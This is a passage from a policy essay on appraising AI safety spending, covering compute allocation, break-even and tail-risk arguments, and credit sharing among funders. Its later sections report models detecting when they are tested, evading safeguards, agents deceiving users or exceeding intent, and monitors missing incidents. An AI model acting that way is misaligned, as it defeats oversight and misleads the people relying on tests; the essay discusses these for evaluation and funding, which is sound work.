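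These percentages follow from assumed inputs and are not measurements of risk. The 75 per cent starting point comes from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and 25 per cent is Gan's lower case. Gan also relied on the AI Futures Project's judgement in setting the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. With that setting, the best schedule leaves a risk of 51 per cent. It would leave 43 per cent if the pause cut the risk to 30 per cent, and 58 per cent if the pause cut it only to 50 per cent. The main calculations also assume that the danger ends when capability research does.

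The starting risk matters most to anyone using the model to justify spending. Whether the risk starts at 75 or 25 per cent, the accumulated danger falls by almost half and customers lose the same services. But for each percentage point of risk removed, customers lose about 0.5 per cent of their services in the first case and 1 per cent in the second. If the risk starts at 5 per cent, the schedule lowers it to 2.6 per cent, and customers lose almost 5 per cent of their services per point. So if a funder is unsure whether the risk is 5 or 75 per cent, their estimate of the services lost per point could vary tenfold.

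### Who should pay at a real company

Gan finds that once capability research uses more than about 64 per cent of a company's compute, taking compute for safety from that research costs less than taking it from customers, however many freed chips customers can use. Anthropic's filing shows that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that extra safety compute at such a company should come from capability research, not from customers whose access it already has to ration.

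That reading is reasonable, but the 73 per cent includes free users and Anthropic's internal use of its models, so the true research share could be below 64 per cent. The conclusion also depends on how quickly extra service loses value to customers. If it loses value more slowly than the square root implies, customers can be the cheaper source of compute even when they have no use for the freed chips. Gan describes the square-root assumption as a choice about how to value services, not an estimate.

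The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has proposed moving compute only after automated AI research passes a set risk threshold. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues from the institute add that any intervention should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research never becomes dangerous. Suppose reserving a minimum share of compute for safety research would cost $6 billion in lost services, and there is a 25 per cent chance of passing the threshold. Waiting until the threshold is passed lowers the expected cost to $1.5 billion, plus the cost of preparing auditors and tests.

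Waiting works only if officials recognise the threshold in time. The AI Futures Project worries that by the time everyone agrees AI has passed one milestone, it may already have passed a more dangerous one. Gan's results also support doing research early in the 18-month period, though they don't show that a company should start years before it. The group recommends piloting a safety minimum of 5 to 20 per cent now, which would cost less than the full proposal and show whether the publication rules work.

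### When safety research makes AI more capable

Safety research can also advance capabilities, which changes both sides of the calculation. The AI Futures Project assumes that putting 25 per cent of compute into safety would advance capabilities as much as putting another 5 per cent into capability research. Gan tests the same ratio, counting each unit of safety compute as a fifth of a unit of capability compute.

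Under Gan's equations and the group's shares, with 5 per cent of compute in capability research, the 18-month period stretches to about 33 months without spillovers and about 28 months with them. Spillovers therefore cut the delay by a third, from 15 months to 10, although the company follows the same rule and the auditors find nothing wrong. The difference could decide whether the policy is feasible, because the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up, which is longer than the delay with spillovers but shorter than the delay without them.

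Spillovers work against anyone who wants the delay, but they give customers better models sooner. In Gan's main case, a constant safety share of 14.5 per cent leaves the risk at 58.1 per cent without spillovers and 58.7 per cent with them. Spillovers also reduce the services that customers lose, and a regulator who knew this in advance could offset that reduction with more safety research, bringing the risk down to about 53 per cent.

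If an appraisal of safety spending includes the commercial gain from a capability improvement, it should also include the extra danger from faster progress. It should include neither if the company would have made the same improvement through its ordinary capability research.

### Why the accounts are hard to check

Much AI research advances both safety and capability. A method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully can prevent harm and make the product more useful. When work advanced both equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so its 6 per cent figure is cautious. Gan adds that the estimate relies on best-effort labels for a single week, and that Anthropic plans its compute as one pool, not by individual workload.

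How a company labels its research can affect its reported safety share more than a change in the research itself. Suppose 6 per cent of a company's research compute goes to work that is clearly about safety, 10 per cent to work that serves both safety and capabilities equally, and 84 per cent to capabilities. The company could report a safety share of 6 per cent, 11 per cent if it splits the mixed work evenly, or 16 per cent if it counts all of it as safety. It could therefore meet a 15 per cent minimum by labelling all the mixed work as safety, without changing how it uses its compute.

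Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every workload, including its user, chip type and purpose. They think the basic method would fail if companies tried to evade a slowdown, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. That is accurate enough to detect the change in their example, where capability research falls from 66 to 20 per cent of compute. But an error of 6 per cent of all compute would be larger than Anthropic's entire safety share, so an auditor could confirm a large slowdown more easily than a small increase in safety research.

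### A tax on AI chips

Jones ends the paper on existential risk by asking whether a tax on graphics processing units should fund safety research. Every buyer of the chips would pay the tax, while a minimum share applies only to the companies that build the most advanced models. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together held about 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If purchases follow the same pattern, a 5 per cent tax on $100 billion of chips would raise $5 billion, of which those three companies would pay $1 billion to $1.5 billion. Much of the rest would come from businesses and researchers who add little to the risk of catastrophe.

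The tax is simple to collect because officials don't have to know what each chip does. For the same reason, it doesn't favour safety research over capability research inside a company. A tax on capability research alone would, but officials would again face the problem of telling the two apart.

Spending the revenue has an opportunity cost too. If manufacturers can't make more chips in the short run, safety researchers who rent chips with the tax money outbid someone else, perhaps a hospital or a company training a dangerous model. Some of the research would also require access to the most advanced models, and money alone doesn't buy that access. If the grants led companies to cut their own safety research, part of the $5 billion would replace spending that would have happened anyway.

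### Does safety research pay for itself?

The commercial case for safety research is that customers value reliable AI. A company that finds a dangerous fault before release avoids lost contracts and an expensive withdrawal. Better safeguards can also bring in revenue sooner by shortening release delays. Gan notes that Anthropic has delayed releases and limited the initial availability of some models so that safety measures could keep up.

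Anthropic's accounts allow a rough break-even test. Moving 1 per cent of all compute from customers to safety would take away almost 4 per cent of the compute that serves customers. A company that already turns customers away can't make up the lost revenue by attracting more of them, so it would have to charge about 4 per cent more for each unit of compute. Some business customers might well pay that for a more reliable product. Breaking even becomes easier once the company has enough chips to serve everyone, because greater trust can then also bring in revenue from new customers.

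Critics can argue that competition would not put so much pressure on caution if caution reliably paid for itself. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* concludes that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails to automate its own research. Anthropic has also loosened its responsible scaling policy to compete with other AI companies. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute described the original policy as a promise to stop building AI systems whose abilities outstripped the company's control over them.

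Supporters can reply that these examples concern slowing down or stopping, which costs far more than a few extra percentage points of safety compute. Some safety research probably does pay for itself. But a company has good reason to do that research without help, so a government that subsidises it may add little. A joint fund adds more by paying for research on rare catastrophes, because almost all of the loss would fall on people outside the company. The fund can't expect the company's revenue to cover the cost of that research, though.

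## Where the accounting fails when benefits are uncertain

A joint fund for research on rare catastrophes has to justify its spending by how much it lowers the risk, and nobody has measured that. Almost any programme can pass a cost-benefit test if the possible loss is large enough, and a single extreme outcome can determine the result. Spending that makes a disaster more likely can look the same in a cost-benefit analysis as spending that prevents one. If no disaster happens, funders can't tell whether their money was the reason.

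### How fast research reduces danger

In Gan's model of risk ceilings, a government promises to keep the monthly danger from advanced AI below a set ceiling. It also promises that no new level of AI capability will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a foreign rival can't catch up. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is.

Without any safety research, running the most advanced model in Gan's scenario for a month would have about a 94 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. That danger is 57 times the ceiling, so the company needs to halve it about 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if all compute goes to safety research, so the company can finish within the 30 months available (18 at full speed plus the 12 that the deadline allows).

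But the 2.9 months depends on Gan's assumption that a year-long pause would cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. Less hopeful forecasts, with equally dangerous models, give very different results:

| Risk left after a year-long pause | Safety productivity compared with Gan's value | Minimum time to reach the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100% | 17 months |
| 50% | 70% | 25 months |
| 60% | 43% | 40 months |

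If productivity is below 57 per cent of Gan's value, the research alone would take more than 30 months, so no policy can keep both promises. Nobody has tried such a pause, so a forecaster would struggle to say whether it would leave a risk of 50 or 60 per cent, but the policy is possible only under the lower forecast.

The company also has to develop the model within the 30 months. Gan proposes putting all compute into safety research for a year, then following the original development schedule a year late. By then the company has four times as much compute, so development needs only 12.5 per cent of it instead of 50 per cent, and safety research can have the rest. This plan works if productivity is at least 69 per cent of Gan's value, though at that level it leaves an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe. Customers also get no service for 30 months. The plan depends on methods learned on today's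 models still protecting later ones. If half of that knowledge is lost as models advance, the plan fails even at Gan's full productivity value.

A government that makes such a promise needs a lower limit on productivity, not just a good average. Suppose productivity is equally likely to be 140 per cent or 20 per cent of Gan's value. The average, 80 per cent, is above the required 69. But at 20 per cent the research takes at least 86 months, so the government has a 50 per cent chance of breaking its promise.

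### Break-even analysis

An appraiser who can't estimate a programme's effect can still calculate how large the effect has to be. The break-even probability is the smallest reduction in risk at which a programme's benefit equals its cost:

Break-even probability = cost ÷ (people at risk × value of a life)

AISI's planned budget for 2025/26 is £66 million. At an assumed £2 million per life, the deaths of all 68 million people in Britain would be a loss of £136 trillion. AISI therefore breaks even if a year's work lowers the chance of everyone's death by about one in two million, which saves 33 lives in expectation.

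This is the best reply to the lack of data on productivity. The government needs only a reason to think the effect is above a stated threshold, not an estimate of the effect. The conclusion holds even if the other inputs are very wrong. If the right value of a life were £1 million, for example, the threshold would still be only one in a million.

The weakness of the reply is that the threshold is so low, even for expensive programmes:

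| Cost of programme | Break-even reduction in the risk of everyone's death |
|---|---|
| £1 million | 1 in 136 million |
| £66 million | 1 in 2 million |
| £1 billion | 1 in 136,000 |
| £30 billion | 1 in 4,500 |

Nobody can tell a reduction of one in two million from one in 20 million, or from no reduction at all. A useless programme can therefore pass the test as easily as a good one if its supporters have a plausible story. The test can't rank programmes either. If one £66 million programme lowers the risk by 1 in 10,000 and another by 1 in 1.9 million, both pass, although the first reduces the risk 190 times as much. A government that funded only programmes that just broke even could spend £136 billion to remove a tenth of a percentage point of risk.

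Comparing AISI with other uses of its budget makes the test harder to pass. If a health programme can save a life for £500,000, it would save 132 lives with AISI's budget. To do as well, AISI would have to lower the risk by about one in 500,000.

It also helps to split the effect into steps. Suppose AISI has a 50 per cent chance of finding a dangerous flaw that the developer missed, and a 10 per cent chance of then persuading the developer to fix it. AISI would break even only if the flaw had at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone. That last number is still a guess, but AISI's past tests provide evidence about the first two. Estimating each step separately also makes it clear that a programme that rarely finds anything, or that developers ignore, does worse than one that gets flaws fixed.

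### When the rarest outcome decides the total

The break-even calculation uses a single loss, but an AI failure could cost anything from a few thousand pounds to the loss of everything. Adding up all the possible losses, weighted by their probabilities, gives a sensible answer only if larger losses become rare quickly enough. Suppose a £1 billion loss has a probability of 1 in 100, and each step up in size is ten times less likely than the last.

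| Size of each loss compared with the one before | Expected cost of the first three losses | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times as large | £10 million, £3 million, £0.9 million | £14 million |
| 10 times as large | £10 million, £10 million, £10 million | No limit |
| 30 times as large | £10 million, £30 million, £90 million | No limit |

Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) showed that ordinary economic assumptions can lead to a total with no limit, a result Weitzman called the "dismal theorem". The theorem concerns any danger that could grow far beyond past experience, so it may apply to AI as well as to the climate.

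The argument starts from the idea that an extra pound is worth more to people when they are poorer. Economists often write its value as C^(−η), where C is consumption compared with today and η measures how strongly people dislike risk. If η is 2, an extra pound is worth four times as much when consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much when consumption has fallen to 1 per cent of today's level. The average of this value over all possible futures is how much people should give up today to have one more pound later.

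The average is finite if future growth follows a bell curve and economists know its spread, because extreme falls are extraordinarily unlikely on such a curve. But they have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, and the true spread could be larger than their estimate. Allowing for every possible spread produces a curve with "fat tails", on which extreme falls are still rare but much more likely than on the bell curve.

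On that curve, the value of an extra pound eventually rises faster than the probability declines as falls in consumption get larger. Suppose economists have the equivalent of ten observations and measure falls in consumption on a logarithmic scale. A fall of 20 is then about 1,000 times less likely than a fall of 10, but it makes an extra pound almost 500 million times more valuable. The average value of an extra pound is therefore infinite. With more data, the value starts to rise faster only at larger falls, but no finite amount of data prevents this.

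Weitzman's paper avoids proposing infinite spending by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which people die. It derives this minimum from the value of a statistical life. The minimum is about 1 per cent of today's level if a life is worth 100 years of consumption, and about 0.1 per cent if it is worth 1,000 years.

The average is now finite, but it depends on the minimum. Suppose consumption has a 1 in 100,000 chance of falling to the minimum and otherwise stays the same. Ignoring interest, people should give up about £1.10 today for an extra pound in the future if the minimum is 1 per cent of current consumption, and about £11 if it is 0.1 per cent. Weitzman thinks the right figure for the loss of civilisation is probably much higher than for an individual death, but that nobody knows how much higher.

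Estimates for AI, such as Jones's, usually avoid infinite results by putting a finite value on a life. The resulting number is usable, but it partly reflects a choice about what to count.

### How often the theorem applies

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, considers the theorem an important warning but thinks it rarely applies, partly because the usual formula for the value of money gives absurd results near zero consumption. If a killer asteroid could hit the Earth and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion, the formula implies that we should pay however small the chance of a collision. Nordhaus prefers to treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

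For avoided-cost claims, a more important objection is that the theorem doesn't include a policy. The expected loss from asteroids may be enormous, but if nothing could stop the largest ones, they shouldn't affect the choice between two defence programmes. Likewise, only the danger from AI that the spending would remove should count.

Nordhaus also argues that scientists can often rule out the most extreme values. Ice cores, for example, suggest that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by no more than about 12°C. Weitzman anticipated this kind of objection, arguing that a limit replaces infinity with a large number, but one whose size depends on the limit, which people may not understand well. His reply is stronger for AI than for the climate, because AI has no equivalent of ice cores.

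Nordhaus examined economic slumps in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and found that output per person fell by more than half in about 1 per cent of the observations. The total stays finite if deeper slumps become rarer faster than an extra pound becomes more valuable. For example, if halving what people have left makes a slump eight times rarer (2³) and an extra pound four times more valuable (2²), the slumps have an exponent of 3 and η is 2, so the total is finite. With the same slumps, the total becomes infinite once η reaches 3.

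Nordhaus puts that cutoff at 4, which he regards as higher than people's normal aversion to risk. This seems too high by 1, because his condition uses the probability of a slump of one exact depth, whereas the data measure the probability of a slump at least that deep. A lower cutoff makes the evidence less reassuring, since Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, put the usual range for η at 2 to 5. Nordhaus's estimates of the exponent run from about 2.3 to 4.5, so the theorem could apply for some values of η in the usual range. The slumps are also an imperfect guide to AI, because each affected a country that could still trade with others and receive aid from them.

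Nordhaus suggests a practical test for whether extreme outcomes dominate a decision. Suppose officials plan for an earthquake that happens once in 100 years and decide to keep buildings 100 metres from the fault. They should then repeat the calculation for earthquakes that happen once in 1,000 and 10,000 years. If the best distance stays near 100 metres, the rarest earthquakes matter little to the decision. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, there is no single best answer, and the officials are choosing which earthquakes to ignore. Analysts appraising AI spending could repeat their calculation for increasingly rare outcomes in the same way and publish each result.

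### Several catastrophes at once

Even when each sum is finite, a government can go wrong by appraising one catastrophe at a time. Martin and Pindyck imagine two future catastrophes, each of which is certain to halve consumption unless the government prevents it. Preventing either one is worth 40 per cent of consumption and costs 35 per cent, so each passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But the government should prevent only one:

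| Catastrophes prevented | Welfare (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|
| Neither | −5.00 |
| One | −4.62 |
| Both | −4.73 |

Preventing both is worth 60 per cent of consumption, not 80. Once people have paid to prevent the first, they are poorer, so each further sacrifice hurts more. Preventing the second is then worth only 33 per cent of what they have left, which is less than it costs.

Other dangers also change the value of dealing with any one of them. If there were only one catastrophe in this example, preventing it would be worth 33 per cent of consumption instead of 40. A second catastrophe makes people poorer in the future, so they gain more from avoiding the first.

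Many small projects can have the same effect as a few large ones. Suppose a country faces a long list of catastrophes, and preventing each is worth 2 per cent of consumption and costs 1.5 per cent. Martin and Pindyck find that the country should prevent only 17 of them if η is 2, and only nine if η is 3. It can also be wrong to start with the most serious catastrophe. In another of their examples, with three catastrophes, the best choice is to prevent the second and third but not the one whose prevention would bring the largest gain.

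None of this matters for a programme as small as AISI, because paying its £66 million, about 0.002 per cent of British GDP, barely changes what the country can afford elsewhere. But a government considering spending on the scale of Jones's average of 8.1 per cent of GDP should appraise AI, pandemics and nuclear war together.

### Spending that makes a disaster more likely

A break-even calculation gives the reduction in risk that would justify a programme's cost, but the programme may increase the risk. Researchers can use a shared computer to build more dangerous models, and some safety research makes AI more capable. An appraisal should therefore compare that threshold with the programme's expected net effect. Suppose a £66 million programme has a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk that everyone in Britain dies by one in a million, and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same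 amount. The expected reduction is one in five million. At £2 million per life, that is worth £27 million, which is less than the programme costs.

Safety spending can also make developers less careful. Suppose a developer's own tests catch 60 per cent of dangerous faults, and a new public laboratory catches half of the rest. The share that nobody catches falls from 40 to 20 per cent. If the developer relies on the laboratory and cuts its own testing until it catches only 20 per cent, that share returns to 40 per cent. Any further cut leaves the public worse off than before the laboratory opened, even though the number of faults the laboratory finds keeps rising.

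The same measure can lower or raise risk depending on its timing. In Gan's scenario, pausing capability research for a month at the start lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 per cent, because researchers learn things that protect against later models. But existing models stay in use during a pause and could cause a catastrophe. From about month 16 of the 18-month period, those models are so dangerous, and so little development remains, that a pause raises the risk. If safety research achieves nothing, a pause raises the risk whenever it happens.

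### Choosing without probabilities

When nobody can give a defensible estimate of how likely a programme is to backfire, some decision theorists recommend minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's regret is the difference between what it achieves and what the best option would have achieved in the same circumstances.

For example, a £50 million research programme avoids £350 million of expected losses if its results mainly protect people, a net gain of £300 million after subtracting its cost. If the results mainly speed up dangerous capabilities, the programme adds £50 million of expected losses, and the net loss is £100 million.

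| Option | If the research mainly protects | If it mainly adds danger | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund it | £300 million gain | £100 million loss | £100 million |
| Don't fund it | £0 | £0 | £300 million |

Minimax regret favours funding the research, because the largest possible regret is £100 million with funding and £300 million without it. Expected value can favour not funding it. If the research has only a 20 per cent chance of being mainly protective, funding it loses £20 million on average (0.2 × £300 million − 0.8 × £100 million). Both rules favour funding only if that chance is above 25 per cent.

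Minimax regret is attractive because a committee can use it without agreeing on the probability that the research is protective. But ignoring that probability is also the rule's main fault, because it leads to the same decision whether the probability is 20 per cent or 1 per cent.

The choice can also depend on an option that nobody wants. Suppose the committee could instead restrict access to large computers, and that doing so would gain £250 million if the research mainly adds danger and lose £200 million if it mainly protects. The largest regret is now £350 million for funding, £300 million for not funding and £500 million for restricting access. Restricting access ranks last, but adding it to the list changes the recommendation from funding to not funding. Whoever decides which options to compare can therefore influence the result.

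### Paying for information first

Funding the programme in stages is often a better answer to the risk of backfiring. Suppose a £10 million pilot would reveal whether the research mainly protects or mainly adds danger, but the delay would reduce the benefit of a protective programme by £20 million. Funding the pilot first would gain £270 million if the research is protective and lose £10 million if it isn't. The largest regret falls to £30 million, and the expected value at a 20 per cent chance of success is a gain of £46 million. The pilot is now the best choice under both minimax regret and expected value.

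Real pilots are less reliable. In this example, the pilot has to be right about two-thirds of the time to be better than not funding the programme at all. A small pilot may also miss harms that appear only on a large scale, such as developers relying on a public laboratory. And if a pilot publishes a dangerous method, stopping the programme afterwards doesn't undo the harm. Staging works best when officials can stop the programme and the early work is safe.

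In Gan's scenario, if a government can rule out only productivity below 69 per cent of Gan's value, keeping both promises costs customers 13 per cent of the value of five years' service. If it knew that productivity matched Gan's full value, a version of the same policy with 7.5 months of research at the start would cost them 4.1 per cent. Better evidence could therefore save customers about two thirds of the cost, without making AI any safer. But officials can't wait indefinitely for that evidence, because research protects more when it is done early.

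### The disaster that didn't happen

A few years without a catastrophe are very weak evidence that a programme works, though its supporters will be tempted to give it the credit. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent if the programme doesn't work and 0.5 per cent if it does, and people start out thinking it is equally likely to work or not. After one year without a catastrophe, they should think there is a 50.1 per cent chance that it works. After ten years, they should think the chance is 51.3 per cent, and it would take almost 600 years without a catastrophe to reach 95 per cent.

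The Y2K computer repairs are the classic example. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies around the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and fixing the fault. When January 2000 passed with few serious failures, some people concluded that the repairs had worked and others that the danger had been a myth.

Sceptics pointed to countries such as Italy, which had prepared much less and also had few problems. The comparison was reasonable but imperfect. Software companies sold the same corrected products everywhere, so countries that spent little benefited from repairs others had paid for. Some of these countries also relied less on computers. An appraiser who treated Italy as showing what would have happened without repairs would therefore underestimate what the repairs achieved.

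There was better evidence for individual systems. Engineers could set the clock forward on an unrepaired copy and watch what happened. Some faults were also missed, including one in a program at a Sheffield hospital laboratory that miscalculated women's ages and gave more than 150 of them wrong results in a prenatal test for Down's syndrome. This evidence shows only that some repairs were worth making. Repairing a bank's payment system could be an excellent investment while checking every office printer was a waste of money, and a single total for the avoided damage would hide the difference.

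### Low risk for another reason

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) illustrates the same problem. The reviewers, who work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well.

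They also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it removed nothing. Earlier in the year, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that another risk was very low.

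If the risk is low because models have limited ability, the safeguards have so far prevented very little harm. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model tries to cause a catastrophe, a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is able to, and a 50 per cent chance that safeguards stop it. The safeguards then lower the risk by 1 in 20,000. If a later model has a 1 in 2 chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the same safeguards lower the risk by 1 in 40, which makes them 500 times as valuable.

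A funder can therefore defend the early spending as preparation for more capable models, but shouldn't credit it for today's low risk. The preparation may be needed soon. METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The 50 per cent in the example might not hold, because a more capable model may be better at getting around safeguards.

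### Measurements to agree in advance

Funders could learn more by deciding, before they spend the money, what to measure and which results would count as failure. They could test the same model with and without a safeguard, in a closed environment where it can't do real damage, which is the closest equivalent to setting a computer's clock forward. If the model fails to cause harm in both cases, the explanation is its limited ability, but if it causes harm only without the safeguard, then the safeguard works.

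OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three kinds of measurement that funders could adapt. Developers can give successive models a fixed set of tests for known problems, such as deceiving users or getting around restrictions. They can also monitor models in real use and have AI agents search for situations in which a model misbehaves. Fixed tests are the easiest to agree on in advance, but models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and a newer model may detect a test that an earlier one did not.

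OpenAI's results suggest that such tests are still useful for comparing models. Models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests, so the tests overstated how often these models would ignore warnings. But models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. Funders can therefore trust the tests' ranking of models more than the exact failure rates.

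Near misses can provide evidence that catastrophes are too rare to provide. METR (2026) grades incidents by how far an AI agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and by how deceptive it was. If funders set the grading criteria beforehand, they can track the number of serious incidents per million tasks. They also need to know how many incidents the monitors miss, since a company with poor monitoring will report fewer. An outside team could estimate this by staging 50 incidents without warning. If the monitors catch 40, they probably miss about a fifth of similar incidents.

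Even good tests can't confirm the tiny effects in a break-even calculation. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in two million would take about six million tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble situations where a catastrophe could happen. Tests are much better at measuring large differences, such as whether a safeguard stops 20 or 80 per cent of simulated attacks, so funders should choose targets that involve differences of that size.

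Once money depends on the results, developers will also have a reason to train their models to pass the tests. An outside body could keep some of the tests secret and replace them regularly, while repeating a few old ones so results stay comparable from year to year.

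## Dividing credit and cost among joint funders

Funders who agree on what a joint project achieved can still claim too much or too little of it. Suppose three governments each give £10 million to a safety project that needs all £30 million and avoids £90 million of costs. If any one had withdrawn, the project would not have gone ahead, so each can truthfully say that its £10 million avoided £90 million of costs. Their claims add up to £270 million, three times what the project achieved. Each government would report a benefit-cost ratio of 9, although the project's ratio is 3.

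Now suppose the project needed only £20 million, so that any two governments could have funded it. Removing any one government would change nothing, so each government's counterfactual effect is zero and none can claim credit for the £90 million that the project still avoids.

The first case is double counting, which an auditor could correct by dividing every claim by three. That correction doesn't help in the second case, because every claim is zero.

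### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, always gives credits that add up to the total. A funder's Shapley value is the amount its arrival adds when the funders join one at a time, averaged over all possible orders of joining.

Three governments can join in six orders. If the project needs all of them, the last to join adds £90 million and the others add nothing. Each government is last in two of the six orders, so its Shapley value is £30 million. If any two are enough, the second to join adds the £90 million. Each government is second in two of the six, so its Shapley value is again £30 million.

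Funders with different roles get different amounts. Suppose the AI Biosecurity Lab, which the British government, OpenAI and Anthropic support jointly, avoids £600 million of losses and could not exist without the government:

| | Government | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab needs both companies: counterfactual effect | £600 million | £600 million | £600 million |
| Lab needs both companies: Shapley value | £200 million | £200 million | £200 million |
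| Either company is enough: counterfactual effect | £600 million | £0 | £0 |
| Either company is enough: Shapley value | £400 million | £100 million | £100 million |

If either company's models are enough, OpenAI makes the difference only when it joins after the government and before Anthropic, which happens in one of the six possible orders. So a fair division of credit depends on whether the lab could have managed with one company's models, which the government didn't say in its announcement.

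The Shapley value is the only method that meets all four conditions set out in Young's *Cost Allocation* (1985). The shares must add up to the total. Members who contribute equally must get equal shares, and a member who never adds anything must get nothing. If the members run two projects, each member's share in the combined project must equal the sum of that member's shares in the two.

### The case for sharing credit

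Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues that funders should use the Shapley value to choose projects as well as to divide credit. In one example, two donors have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units of benefit, or each can fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10. If each expects the other to back the joint project, each calculates a counterfactual effect of 15 units from joining it and 10 from funding a separate project. Both therefore join, and together they produce 15 units instead of the 20 they could have produced separately. Each donor's Shapley value from the joint project is 7.5, so donors who compared Shapley values would choose the separate projects.

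Sempere also applies the method to money that one funder attracts from another. In one example, a charity spends $1 million on bed nets, which persuades a foundation to add $400,000 that would otherwise have done half as much good elsewhere. The charity can claim a counterfactual effect of $1.2 million and the foundation $400,000. Together, these claims exceed what they spent on nets by $200,000. Their Shapley values are $1.1 million and $300,000. A government that counts the private money its scheme attracts should likewise leave some of the credit to the companies that paid it.

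### The case for counterfactuals

The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) replies that credits need not add up. If two of three judges vote for a debater, each of those two judges made the difference, and so did the debater. The post relies on the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument against dividing a benefit equally among the people who produce it. Four people can save 100 lives if they all take part in a rescue, but one of them could instead save 50 lives alone. If that person counted only an equal share of the rescue, 25 lives, they would leave to save the 50, and 50 more people would die.

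This is a good argument against equal shares but not against the Shapley value, which accounts for what each person could do alone. Sempere (2020) points out in *Shapley Values II* that the fourth rescuer's Shapley value is 62.5 lives for joining, compared with 50 for going elsewhere.

The philosopher Toby Ord raised a stronger objection, which Sempere quotes. Suppose one of the two donors has already paid $1,000 into the joint project. The other can now produce 15 units of benefit by completing it or 10 by donating elsewhere. If the second donor simply uses the Shapley value, she counts only 7.5 units for completing the project, compares that with 10, and makes the worse choice. Ord suggests treating decisions that others have already made as fixed, and sharing credit only among those who can still change their minds.

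Sempere objects that Ord's rule lets funders manipulate one another. A government that pledges early to its favourite project could draw in money that others would have spent better. This is a risk when countries announce contributions at different times, but it is a reason to negotiate before anyone pledges. Once the money is spent, the second donor should still complete the project.

Counterfactual reasoning also has to include what the other funders would do with their money. Suppose the three governments' £30 million project avoids only £20 million of costs. If two of them have already spent their £10 million each, the third should pay, because its £10 million secures £20 million in savings. If the other two would get their money back, the third should withdraw, because withdrawing saves the three governments £30 million and loses them only £20 million. A government that wrongly assumes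 the others' money is already spent would pay when it should withdraw.

Neither rule replaces a joint plan. Suppose three funders are each considering spending £10 million on an attempt to solve the same safety problem. Each attempt has an independent 50 per cent chance of success, and a solution would prevent £50 million of losses.

| Attempts | Expected losses avoided | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
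| 1 | £25 million | £10 million | £15 million |
| 2 | £37.5 million | £20 million | £17.5 million |
| 3 | £43.75 million | £30 million | £13.75 million |

With three attempts, each funder's Shapley value is about £4.6 million after costs, so all three attempts seem worth funding, even though adding the third loses £3.75 million. A funder who expects the other two to go ahead will correctly stay out, but if all three expect that, nobody tries. The funders need to agree that only two attempts will go ahead, and they could still split the cost three ways.

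A reader's comment on the blog post sensibly suggests using Shapley values to assign credit and counterfactuals to make decisions. In an annual report, a funder could state the project's total benefit and its own Shapley share. When deciding whether to renew its grant, it should ask what would happen without the money.

### Who counts as a funder

The Shapley value does not depend on how much each member pays. If a project that avoids £90 million in costs needs £29 million from a government and £1 million from a foundation, both are essential, so each gets £45 million of credit. If an appraiser treats every pound as a separate member, the government's credit is £87 million and the foundation's is £3 million.

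Including what the money could have done elsewhere gives a result in between. Suppose either funder could have avoided £2 of costs for every pound spent on other projects. The government starts with £58 million of credit and the foundation with £2 million. They split the remaining £30 million equally, which gives them £73 million and £17 million.

A funder can also gain credit by dividing itself into parts. In Sempere's example, an Indian state spends $60 million on vaccinations, and a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that lead another 500,000 people to get vaccinated. If the state counts as one member, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations at $0.40 each. If the state counts as ten essential agencies, the charity gets credit for about 45,000 at $2.20 each. Joint funders should agree on a list of members before they know the results. Otherwise, a country whose science ministry,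 treasury and testing institute each count separately could take credit from a country that counts as one member.

### The Tennessee Valley dams

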